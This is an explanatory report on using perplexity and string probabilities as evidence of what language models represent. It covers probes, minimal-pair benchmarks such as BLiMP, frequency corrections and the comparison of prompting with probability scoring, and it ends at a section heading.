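# Perplexity as evidence of what a language model internally represents

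## What perplexity measures and what it is asked to show

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The lower the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually follow, the higher the text's perplexity. Engineers use perplexity mainly to compare models. Linguists and interpretability researchers (who study what goes on inside trained models) also use it to draw conclusions about what a model represents internally. They compare the probabilities of chosen sentences, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, and infer from the presence or absence of a difference whether the model represents a concept such as grammaticality, possibility, truth or a social stereotype. The evidence for these conclusions comes entirely from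 the model's output.

Perplexity began in speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM presented it in 1977 as a measure of how difficult a recognition task is. The task is easier when the recogniser has only a few plausible next words to choose from than when it has hundreds. According to *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter in the August 2025 draft of Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook, the IBM group was also the first to use the terms "perplexity" and "language model" for this technology. The group used n-gram models, which estimate the next word from counts of short word sequences. The question of what such a model represents internally hardly arose, because it is little more than a table of those counts.

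### From tokens to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the dominant way to build this vocabulary, which is to start with single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent adjacent pair as a new unit until the vocabulary reaches its target size. A common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

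For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the model gives each token a probability conditional on the tokens before it. The log-probability of the text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The surprisal of a token is the negative of its log-probability, $-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which equals the inverse of the string probability with the $n$th root taken:

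$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(x)\right) = P(x)^{-1/n}$$

Surprisal is in nats if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms. Perplexity is the same either way, provided the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm. The first token has nothing before it, so researchers either put a start marker in front of the text or leave the first token out of the sum.

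Take a text of four tokens, and then the same text with a less probable third token:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability after the change | Surprisal after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Whole string | 0.0025 | 5.99 | 0.00025 | 8.29 |
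| Perplexity | 4.47 | | 7.95 | |

A perplexity of 4.47 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among about four and a half equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter illustrates this with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", although all three words remain possible at every step.

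Perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens that occur in the text. Samuelsson, in *Grammar Specialization Through Entropy Thresholds* (1994), distinguishes this measured perplexity from what he calls local perplexity, the exponential of the expected surprisal over all possible next words at one point. Measured perplexity uses only the probability of the word that occurs at that point, so two models can assign that word the same probability and still assign different probabilities to every other word.

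Because perplexity averages over tokens, a single improbable token raises it less in a longer text. A tenfold drop in the probability of one token multiplies the perplexity by 1.78 in the four-token text, but by only 1.12 in a text of twenty tokens. Log-probability and perplexity can also rank two texts in opposite orders. Adding a fifth token with probability 0.5 to the original four halves the string probability to 0.00125, but it also lowers the perplexity to 3.81. A researcher comparing sentences of unequal length therefore has to choose between the two measures, and the choice can determine which sentence ranks higher.

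Language models are also usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which, as Serrano and colleagues explain, is the logarithm of perplexity on the training text. Training rewards whatever makes the next token more predictable, including grammar, facts, word frequency, topic, stock phrases and the habits of a particular kind of website. Perplexity combines the effects of all of these into one number, from which their separate contributions can't be recovered.

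### From hidden state to probability

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process a text through a stack of layers. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives the standard description: at every layer and every token position the model computes a hidden state, a vector of $d$ numbers. The probabilities come from the last layer only. Call the final hidden state at one position $h$. The model multiplies it by an output matrix that has one row $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit:

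$$z_v = u_v \cdot h$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

(Many models also rescale $h$ before this step, which does not affect the argument.) With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the text continues with the second token, only its probability, 0.24, is used to compute the perplexity.

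Now suppose that a researcher wants to know which of two tokens, $a$ or $b$, the model favours at some point. The denominators cancel, and what remains is

$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h$$

So the comparison depends on the hidden state $h$ only along a single direction, the difference between two rows of the output matrix. Changes in $h$ at right angles to that direction do not affect it. A similar restriction applies to the probability of a single token. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) traces how a small change in a hidden state passes through the logits and the softmax to the output. In the simplest case, where the change is at the last layer, the log-probability of token $v$ shifts by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change in all logits, so a change that raises every logit equally has no effect.

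A model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096 computes about 135,000 numbers at each token position (33 × 4,096, counting the initial embedding), or about 540,000 for a four-token text. Perplexity reduces these to one number. Most of the information is lost because the researcher keeps only one probability per position, then averages, and never looks at the earlier layers. The output matrix need not lose much, since the full list of logits can preserve nearly everything in the final hidden state.

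### Two meanings of "represents"

A researcher who writes that a model represents a concept may mean that the concept can be read off the model's hidden states, or that the model uses it, so that the concept as encoded in those states affects the output. Testing these two properties takes different experiments. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) calls them decodability and causal impact, and requires both before it counts a mechanistic analysis as reliable.

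The usual test of decodability is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the concept is present. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant, written $Wh + b$ in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). *LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical procedure to probe for whether an answer is correct. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs both through the model, and fits a separate logistic regression at each layer to the hidden states of the last token. It then chooses the layer whose probe best separates correct from incorrect answers on a development set and reports that probe's scores on a test set. The last token is a natural choice because the model has by then processed everything before it, but averaging the hidden states of several tokens is also common.

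An even simpler probe is the difference-of-means direction. Let $\mu_1$ be the average hidden state of the sentences that have the property and $\mu_0$ the average of those that lack it. The direction is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and the score of a new hidden state is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_0) \cdot h$$

For example, if each hidden state has two numbers, sentences about possible events might average (2, 1) and sentences about impossible events (0, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). The threshold is 2, the score of their midpoint, (1, 1). A new sentence with the hidden state (1.5, 3) scores 3, so it is classified as describing a possible event. The second number does not affect the score because the two averages do not differ on it.

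A successful probe may not have detected the concept it was trained to find. If the sentences in one class are also longer, or contain rarer words, the probe can pick up length or rarity instead. It can also succeed by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. They assign random labels to word types and check how well a probe learns them. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels provides little evidence about the concept. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies whether models encode the direction of cause and effect, sets a stricter standard. The probe must recover the right answer, recover the opposite answer when the researchers reverse the causal relation in an otherwise matched item, and beat control directions, which should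 perform at chance.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear regression on hidden states predicts the log-probability of the text so far moderately well. Probes and perplexity therefore don't provide independent evidence, and a probe trained to detect grammaticality might in principle be detecting probability instead. Li and Kim test for this in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) by fitting probes to sentence sets in which probability and grammaticality are no longer correlated.

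To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on its hidden states. They remove a direction, or replace a hidden state with one from another text, and check whether the output changes. A probe can recover information that the model does not use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies models that predict sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state produces each visible symbol. An ideal predictor would keep an estimate of that unseen state. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe recovered this estimate well, but intervening on it failed to steer the output, even when the researchers replaced the full hidden state at the site of the intervention. The output evidently did not depend on that copy of the estimate. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) cites earlier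 work in which researchers removed decoded features without affecting the model's behaviour. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the model does encode, because the model may encode it in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

### Two inferences and their assumptions

Researchers who argue from perplexity either infer a representation from a difference in probability or infer its absence from the lack of a difference. Each inference requires its own assumptions, and comparing models requires a further one. The literature has no agreed names for these assumptions, so the five labels below are this report's own.

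Suppose a model gives "The nurse drank the coffee because she was tired" a higher probability than "The nurse drank the gravel because she was tired". A researcher might conclude that the model represents the difference between possible and impossible events. This conclusion requires the *matching assumption*, which is that the compared sentences differ in nothing that affects probability except the concept. These sentences violate it because "coffee" often follows "drank" in ordinary text and "gravel" almost never does, so a model that tracked only which words occur together would show the same preference. The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test, which researchers have long used to study grammar. Averaging over many pairs cancels accidental mismatches but not systematic ones, such as the impossible object always being the one that appears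 less often with its verb.

The same inference requires the *location assumption*, which is that the probability difference arises from the words that carry the concept. A model that predicts from left to right gives identical probabilities to "The nurse drank the" in both sentences, so those tokens don't contribute to the difference. But the tokens after the changed word do. "Because she was tired" is a good reason to drink coffee and an odd one to drink gravel, and a score for the whole sentence combines its surprisal with that of "gravel" itself. In the four-token example, lowering the fourth probability from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the perplexity to 7.95, the same value produced by lowering the third from 0.1 to 0.01. Token-by-token surprisals would show which probability had changed.

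If both assumptions hold, a probability difference is good evidence that the model's output is sensitive to the concept. This tells us more about whether the model uses the concept than about whether the concept can be decoded from its internal states. It doesn't identify the mechanism, which might be one internal variable for possibility or many separate associations that happen to produce the same results.

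It is harder to use perplexity to show that a model does not represent something. Suppose a model gives a false answer the same probability as the true one, or a higher probability. To conclude that the model does not represent which answer is true, a researcher must make the *single-wording assumption*, that the probability of one string can stand for the probability of its meaning. But a meaning usually has several wordings, which divide its probability among them. If the true answer has five wordings with a probability of 0.04 each, its total probability is 0.20. A false answer with only one wording, at 0.10, is half as probable as the true answer but more probable than any single wording of it.

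Inferring that a concept is absent also requires the *readout assumption*, which is that whatever the hidden states encode about the concept affects the output probabilities being scored. The formula for comparing two tokens shows how this can fail, because a concept encoded along a direction at right angles to $u_a - u_b$ has no effect on the comparison, even though a probe can find it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, the hidden states encoded whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's own output matrix expressed the difference in its choice of verb. In the smaller Pythia-1B, when the researchers attached the output matrix from training step 1,000 to hidden states from step 256, the loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages fell by 1.50 nats, so perplexity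 fell without any change in the hidden states. These results come from early training, so they show that the readout assumption can fail but not how often it does in a finished model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* measures the gap directly in finished models by subtracting the accuracy of the model's Yes/No probabilities from the accuracy of a probe on the same items. A large positive value means that a null result from the output would have been misleading.

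Inferring from a lower perplexity that one model represents a concept better than another also requires the *common-scale assumption*, that perplexities from different models measure the same thing and can be compared. This assumption sometimes holds, as with three n-gram models in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, which were all trained on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and condition on zero, one and two previous words. Their perplexities on the same test text are 962, 170 and 109, which fairly rank how well they predict it. The chapter adds that the comparison is valid only if the models have identical vocabularies. Different vocabularies can split the same string into different numbers of tokens, and a string probability of 0.0025 gives a perplexity of 4.47 over four tokens but 3.31 over five.

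Perplexity also depends on the scoring procedure. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores one version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2 in two ways. GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. When the text is cut into separate blocks of that length, the tokens at the start of each block have almost no context, and the perplexity is 19.44. When the blocks overlap, so that nearly every token has at least 512 others before it, the perplexity is 16.44. A three-point gap between two published figures could therefore come from the scoring method alone.

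### Models available for scoring

Anyone with the weights of an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from those before it, can compute the model's perplexity on any sentence. Hugging Face notes that perplexity is not well defined for masked models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides.

Researchers may be unable to get the probabilities they need from commercial models that run only on the provider's servers. As of September 2026, OpenAI's API reference lists an option that returns log-probabilities for text the model generates, but scoring a chosen sentence requires them for text the researcher supplies. The option also may not work on every model. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's documentation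 includes a sample response that names GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, and has fields for log-probabilities, but the sample does not establish that the model fills them in.

Users' reports on whether models return log-probabilities are mixed. On OpenAI's forum, one user writes in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model since o1-preview has returned them. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who ran tests got them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though requests for two or more alternative tokens per position often ended in server errors. On Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about Gemini in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* and learned that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support log-probabilities. The answer did not cover Google's own interface.

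Studies that check perplexity against hidden states use open-weight models such as Pythia, OLMo and Llama, because reading hidden states requires access to the weights. Applying the findings to the largest commercial systems is therefore an extrapolation.

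## Grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky gave linguists a reason to distrust probability as evidence about grammar. English speakers recognise his sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, although probably nobody had said it before, and they reject the same words in reverse order. Chomsky wrote that if we ranked all word sequences of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, we would find grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) accept this but argue that probability can still reveal what a model has learned about grammar if researchers compare the right sentences.

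Speakers' judgments, too, measure grammaticality only indirectly. Speakers report how acceptable a sentence is, and *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) notes that acceptability also depends on meaning, context and non-linguistic factors such as sentence length.

### From single verbs to whole sentences

Comparing matched sentences grew out of a narrower test. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied LSTMs, a kind of network that reads text one word at a time and was standard before transformers. They gave a language model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compared the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would wrongly favor "is". The location assumption holds automatically here, because the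 words before the verb are identical and the words after it aren't compared.

Over a large sample of Wikipedia sentences, the language model gave the wrong verb form the higher probability 6.78% of the time. A network trained to predict the verb's number from the preceding common nouns alone was wrong only 4.2% of the time. Most sentences are easy because the subject is usually close to its verb. The language model's error rate rose steeply when nouns of the opposite number came between the two, and on the hardest sentences the model did worse than chance. A Google model with about a billion parameters, then among the best available, did only slightly better than the small LSTM on the same sentences, with an error rate of 28.5% after a single misleading noun, against 32.6%.

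Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, extended the comparison to whole sentences. They wanted a supplement to perplexity because syntactically difficult sentences are rare, so a model's perplexity depends mostly on how well it predicts stock phrases and meaning. They cite an earlier comparison in which a model had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors as the LSTM on difficult agreement. They used templates to generate about 350,000 sentence pairs, such as "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The farmer near the parents smile".

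Some grammatical rules can't be tested at a single word. "Ever" is one of a class of words that, roughly speaking, need a negation earlier in the sentence, so "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The error lies in the relation between "most" and "ever", and a researcher comparing the two openings has to score the full sentences.

But these sentences also differ in how common their openings are. Marvin and Linzen's n-gram model chose correctly in only 6% of such pairs, presumably because "most students" is more frequent than "no students". Their LSTM chose correctly in 40%. A plot of its word-by-word probabilities suggested that it did distinguish the sentences at "ever", but not by enough to offset the higher probability of the ungrammatical sentence's opening. Because the matching assumption failed, the LSTM looked insensitive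 to a rule that its predictions partly followed.

The standard collection of pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts in English, using templates written by linguists and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The sentences in each pair are matched for length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, because the researchers think probability can stand in for acceptability only if length and wording are controlled. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

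| | Correct on BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 61.2 |
| Transformer-XL | 69.6 |
| LSTM | 69.8 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 |
| Individual human judges | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model's score suggests that local word sequences alone aren't enough to solve the benchmark, though they do beat the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-2 came within about two points of human judges on most kinds of agreement but was 14 points behind on islands, which are parts of a sentence from which a question word can't be moved ("Which is John fixing bikes?").

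Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a high score as proof that a model has learned a human-like rule. Several of their contrasts test whether a model links a question word to its gap, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". The models did fairly well when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a necessary gap, but failed when it contained a gap it shouldn't have. A model with a general rule about question words and gaps should have passed both tests. A researcher who had tried only the easier contrast would have concluded that the models had learned the rule.

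*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. BLiMP's labels are also a problem. Native speakers don't always prefer the sentence labelled acceptable, so a model marked wrong on such a pair may match their judgments. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) treats a label as unsupported when no more than half the human judges choose the sentence meant to be acceptable.

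### Messages and errors

For years researchers justified minimal pairs informally, by saying that everything except grammar was held constant. Hu and colleagues replace this with an account of how text comes to be written. A writer has a message in mind and expresses it either grammatically or with an error. The probability of a string $s$ is then a sum over every message $m$ that could have produced it, and over both ways of expressing that message:

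$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability that someone wants to convey the message, $g = 1$ means they express it grammatically, and $g = 0$ means they make an error. To keep the algebra simple, Hu and colleagues count the choice of wording as part of the message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are therefore two messages, each with exactly one grammatical string.

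Take a grammatical string $s$ that expresses message $m$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of making an error. Almost all of the string's probability comes from people who meant $m$ and expressed it correctly:

$$P(s) \approx (1 - \varepsilon)\, P(m)$$

People who meant something else and wrote $s$ by mistake also add to the probability of $s$, but the addition is negligible unless $s$ is a single error away from a far more probable message.

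Now take an ungrammatical string $s'$ that is one error away from $s$. No message has $s'$ as its correct expression, so the terms with $g = 1$ disappear. Suppose that a writer could make any of $K$ different errors at each step, all equally likely, and that each further error is again a factor of $\varepsilon$ less likely. If $m$ is the only message near $s'$, the probability of this particular one-error string is

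$$P(s') \approx (1 - \varepsilon)\, \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\, P(m)$$

Dividing one by the other removes the message:

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose, for example, that the error rate is 0.01 and there are 20 possible errors. The grammatical string is then 2,000 times as probable as its partner, a difference of 7.6 nats. This ratio doesn't depend on how plausible the message is, so a minimal pair can use implausible sentences as long as both are equally implausible.

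If the two strings express different messages, $m$ and $m'$, the messages no longer cancel:

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{P(m)}{P(m')}$$

The order reverses when $m'$ is more than $K/\varepsilon$ times as probable as $m$. Hu and colleagues found such a reversal in GPT-2, which gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and most of its probability comes from the second because people write about one moon far more often than about several. If the message about one moon were 5,000 times as probable as the message about several, then with the illustrative ratio of 2,000, "The moon emerge" would be about two and a half times as probable as "The moons emerge".

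This example also shows that changing only one word doesn't guarantee a good pair. Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair as one in which the ungrammatical sentence is very probably a faulty version of the same message as the grammatical one. But when they discuss the moon sentences, they count any grammatical and ungrammatical strings that differ by one edit as a minimal pair, including this one. If one moon is a much more likely topic, the pair doesn't meet their definition. They give a clearer example of the same problem in "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model may give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability only because "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia".

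The matching assumption therefore doesn't require the messages to be equally probable, only that the difference in their probabilities be small compared with the drop in probability that an error causes. Nobody knows the size of that drop for a given contrast and model, so we can't use the account to certify an individual pair, though it does explain which pairs are risky.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) provides good evidence that the message's effect on probability largely cancels when the two sentences in a pair are compared. White and Arase regenerated all 67 BLiMP contrasts with common, rare and very rare words, and tested seven base models (models without further training to follow instructions). From the common to the very rare set, the log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 on average. The ungrammatical sentences also became much less probable, so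 accuracy (how often a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability) fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on the properties of particular words, such as whether a verb can take an object or whether a noun refers to a man or a woman. Accuracy on word-form contrasts, such as agreement, held steady or rose slightly. A model that hasn't learned that "loll" takes no object can't identify "were lolled by the gasman" as an error. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) had found a related weakness in earlier models. The verb forms they were likely to generate mostly agreed with their subjects, but they did poorly on agreement with unlikely verbs.

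### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. For English, they used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3-70B. For Chinese, they used a GPT-2 of similar size trained on Chinese text and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B. None of these models had been further trained to follow instructions.

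Hu and colleagues predict that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair will be correlated across pairs, because both depend on the probability of the shared message. If grammaticality alone determined probability, every ungrammatical sentence would have a similar probability, close to zero. They also predict that the correlation will weaken as the sentences in a pair diverge in meaning, which they measure as the distance between sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together). Both predictions largely held in both languages. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have correlated probabilities under almost any language model, including one that had learned no grammar.

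A more demanding prediction is that the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair should correlate with the difference in log-probability. Ratings reflect both how plausible a message is and how well the sentence expresses it, and taking the difference within a pair cancels the plausibility, as it does for the probabilities. The English test used sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The rating differences correlated with the log-probability differences in both languages.

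As predicted, the English correlation weakened for pairs that were less closely matched in meaning, but the Chinese results showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how well they matched, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embedding model was worse at measuring meaning. There were also few Chinese pairs. Sorting them into ten groups by distance in meaning left at most about 20 in each group, too few for a stable correlation. The Chinese result is better read as a failure to confirm the prediction than as evidence against it.

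Finally, the account predicts that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the pairs are pooled. Hu and colleagues measured separation by the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On five English datasets, no score they tried had an AUC above 0.75, while the same models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. Both figures are the share of comparisons ranked correctly, so matching improves on the best pooled result by only about five points.

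The confirmed predictions support using minimal pairs as a measuring instrument, but they don't show that a model contains a separate variable for grammaticality. The account describes how people produce text, so any model that approximates the distribution of that text closely enough should show the same patterns, whatever mechanism it uses.

### The demand for a threshold

Some linguists regard the need for pairs as a sign that something is missing from language models. Hu and colleagues cite Roni Katzir, who argued in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to these models. They also cite Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther, who pointed out in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. Leivada and her co-authors argue that if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, grammatical sentences would fall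 above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings unless the model gives every ungrammatical string a probability of exactly zero. Marvin and Linzen had already explained why in a footnote that credits earlier work by Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so fewer than $1/t$ strings can have a probability greater than $t$. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no longest one. Infinitely many of them therefore fall below any threshold above zero. Language models don't give every ungrammatical string zero probability, and their users wouldn't want them to, because a useful model has to cope with text that contains mistakes.

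The critics could ask instead for a threshold among sentences of the same length, which is how Chomsky framed the matter. The argument from infinity doesn't apply to such a threshold, but the message term is still a problem. In White and Arase's experiment, replacing the most frequent words with the rarest lowered the log-probability by 2.58 per word. For a five-word sentence, that is a drop of 12.9, or a factor of about 400,000 in probability if the logarithms are natural. A difference in word frequency that large would outweigh an error that lowers the probability by a factor of 2,000.

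Without a threshold, string probability alone can't be used to accept a very improbable sentence without comparing it with another, as an English speaker does with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Katzir's criticism therefore holds for the output probability. The model may still have learned grammar, however, and whether the criticism holds for the whole model depends on what the hidden states encode. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* examines hidden states because string probability works poorly outside paired comparisons.

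Hu and colleagues find the overlap puzzling because current models almost always generate grammatical text. Their account allows for both facts. The total probability of all ungrammatical strings is only about $\varepsilon$, so a model sampling from its own distribution will rarely produce one. But that total does not determine how an ungrammatical sentence with an ordinary message ranks against a grammatical sentence with a strange one.

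### Correcting for length and frequency

If a sentence's message blurs the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a researcher can try to correct for part of its effect. Long sentences and rare words both lower the probability of a string, and sentence length and word frequency are easy to measure. The simplest correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to using perplexity.

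The best-known correction for frequency as well is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012. It subtracts what the log-probability would have been if each token had occurred at its ordinary frequency regardless of context, and then divides by length:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\log P(s) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i)\right)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the overall frequency of token $x_i$. Suppose a sentence of four common tokens has a log-probability of −20, and the frequencies of its tokens alone would give −28. Its SLOR is 8 divided by 4, or 2. A sentence of four rare tokens might have a log-probability of −36, compared with −48 from frequency alone, which gives a SLOR of 3. The second sentence is almost nine million times less probable but gets the higher score, because context raised the probability of its tokens further above their overall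 frequencies. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, between each token and the tokens before it.

SLOR is part of a line of work by Clark, Lappin and colleagues. According to *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020), they argue that suitably normalised probabilities can largely model graded judgments of acceptability. The account of messages and errors explains why such corrections could help. Rare messages tend to need rare words and longer sentences, so correcting for both reduces variation in the message term and makes an error's effect on probability easier to see.

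In Hu and colleagues' tests, SLOR and the average log-probability consistently separated the pooled sentences better than the three other scores, including raw probability, but neither exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Frequency and length are only part of what makes a message improbable. "The moons emerge", for example, is improbable even though it is short and contains no rare words. SLOR also depends on token frequencies in the training data, which developers seldom publish, so Hu and colleagues estimated them from a public sample of web text.

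Correcting for length and word frequency matters less when comparing the two sentences in a pair. Dividing by length can't change which sentence scores higher if both have the same number of tokens, and correcting for frequency can't change it if both contain the same tokens in a different order. If a pair swaps one word for another, such as "no" for "most", the frequency correction could help in principle. Marvin and Linzen tried a similar correction in preliminary experiments, but it didn't significantly improve the results overall. They also argued that it shouldn't be necessary for a model that adequately captures grammaticality.

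### Scoring sentences and asking about them

A researcher can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with measuring sentence probabilities directly. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. For the syntax tests they used 390 pairs from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, a similar collection. In one condition they asked about each sentence separately, for example whether "Every child has studied" is a good sentence of English, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In another they showed both sentences and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaging over both orders.

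Comparing the sentences' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. As the task moved further from predicting the next word, the probability differences from the questions also correlated less with those from the sentences. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that the model lacks the grammatical generalisation, because answering also requires the model to have learned what "good sentence" means and how to apply that to a quoted sentence. They propose treating string probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as performance, following linguists' distinction between what speakers know and what they do on a given occasion. Katzir rejects that distinction for language models. He argues that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that more time or resources would not correct their errors as they might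 a person's.

Part of the gap arises because scoring compares two sentences, while a yes-or-no question about a single sentence requires an absolute judgment, for which string probability is poorly suited. When Hu and Levy put both sentences in one question, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance. White and Arase instead removed this disadvantage by asking about each sentence separately and checking which got the higher probability of "Yes". Even so, Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, was right on only 56.4% of pairs with common words, compared with 78.3% when they scored the sentences directly.

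The same disagreement appears in an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dentella, Günther and Leivada questioned three language models in 2023 and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards saying yes. Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that models align with human judgments on key constructions when researchers compare probabilities within minimal pairs. Leivada and her co-authors answered that this applies an easier standard to models than to people, who had judged the sentences one at a time. Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. A model's answers are the relevant evidence of whether it can report on grammar as a speaker can. They are poor evidence that its predictions are insensitive to grammar, since a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" would answer badly whatever it had learned about sentence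 structure.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that models tend to favour particular answer positions, so a multiple-choice score may partly measure that preference. It therefore presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the answer stays the same.

The advantage of scoring may not hold for the largest models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested several model families, including Qwen3.5, on 282 handmade pairs. The pairs concern focus, which is how the meaning of a word like "only" depends on which part of the sentence is emphasised. String probabilities were above chance for every model, while questions worked only with sufficiently large ones. But for those larger models, asking could be more reliable than scoring when the sentences departed from the model's usual writing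 style. An unusual style lowers a string's probability without making it ungrammatical, and a model capable enough to answer the question can sometimes answer correctly despite the style.

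## Grammaticality read from hidden states

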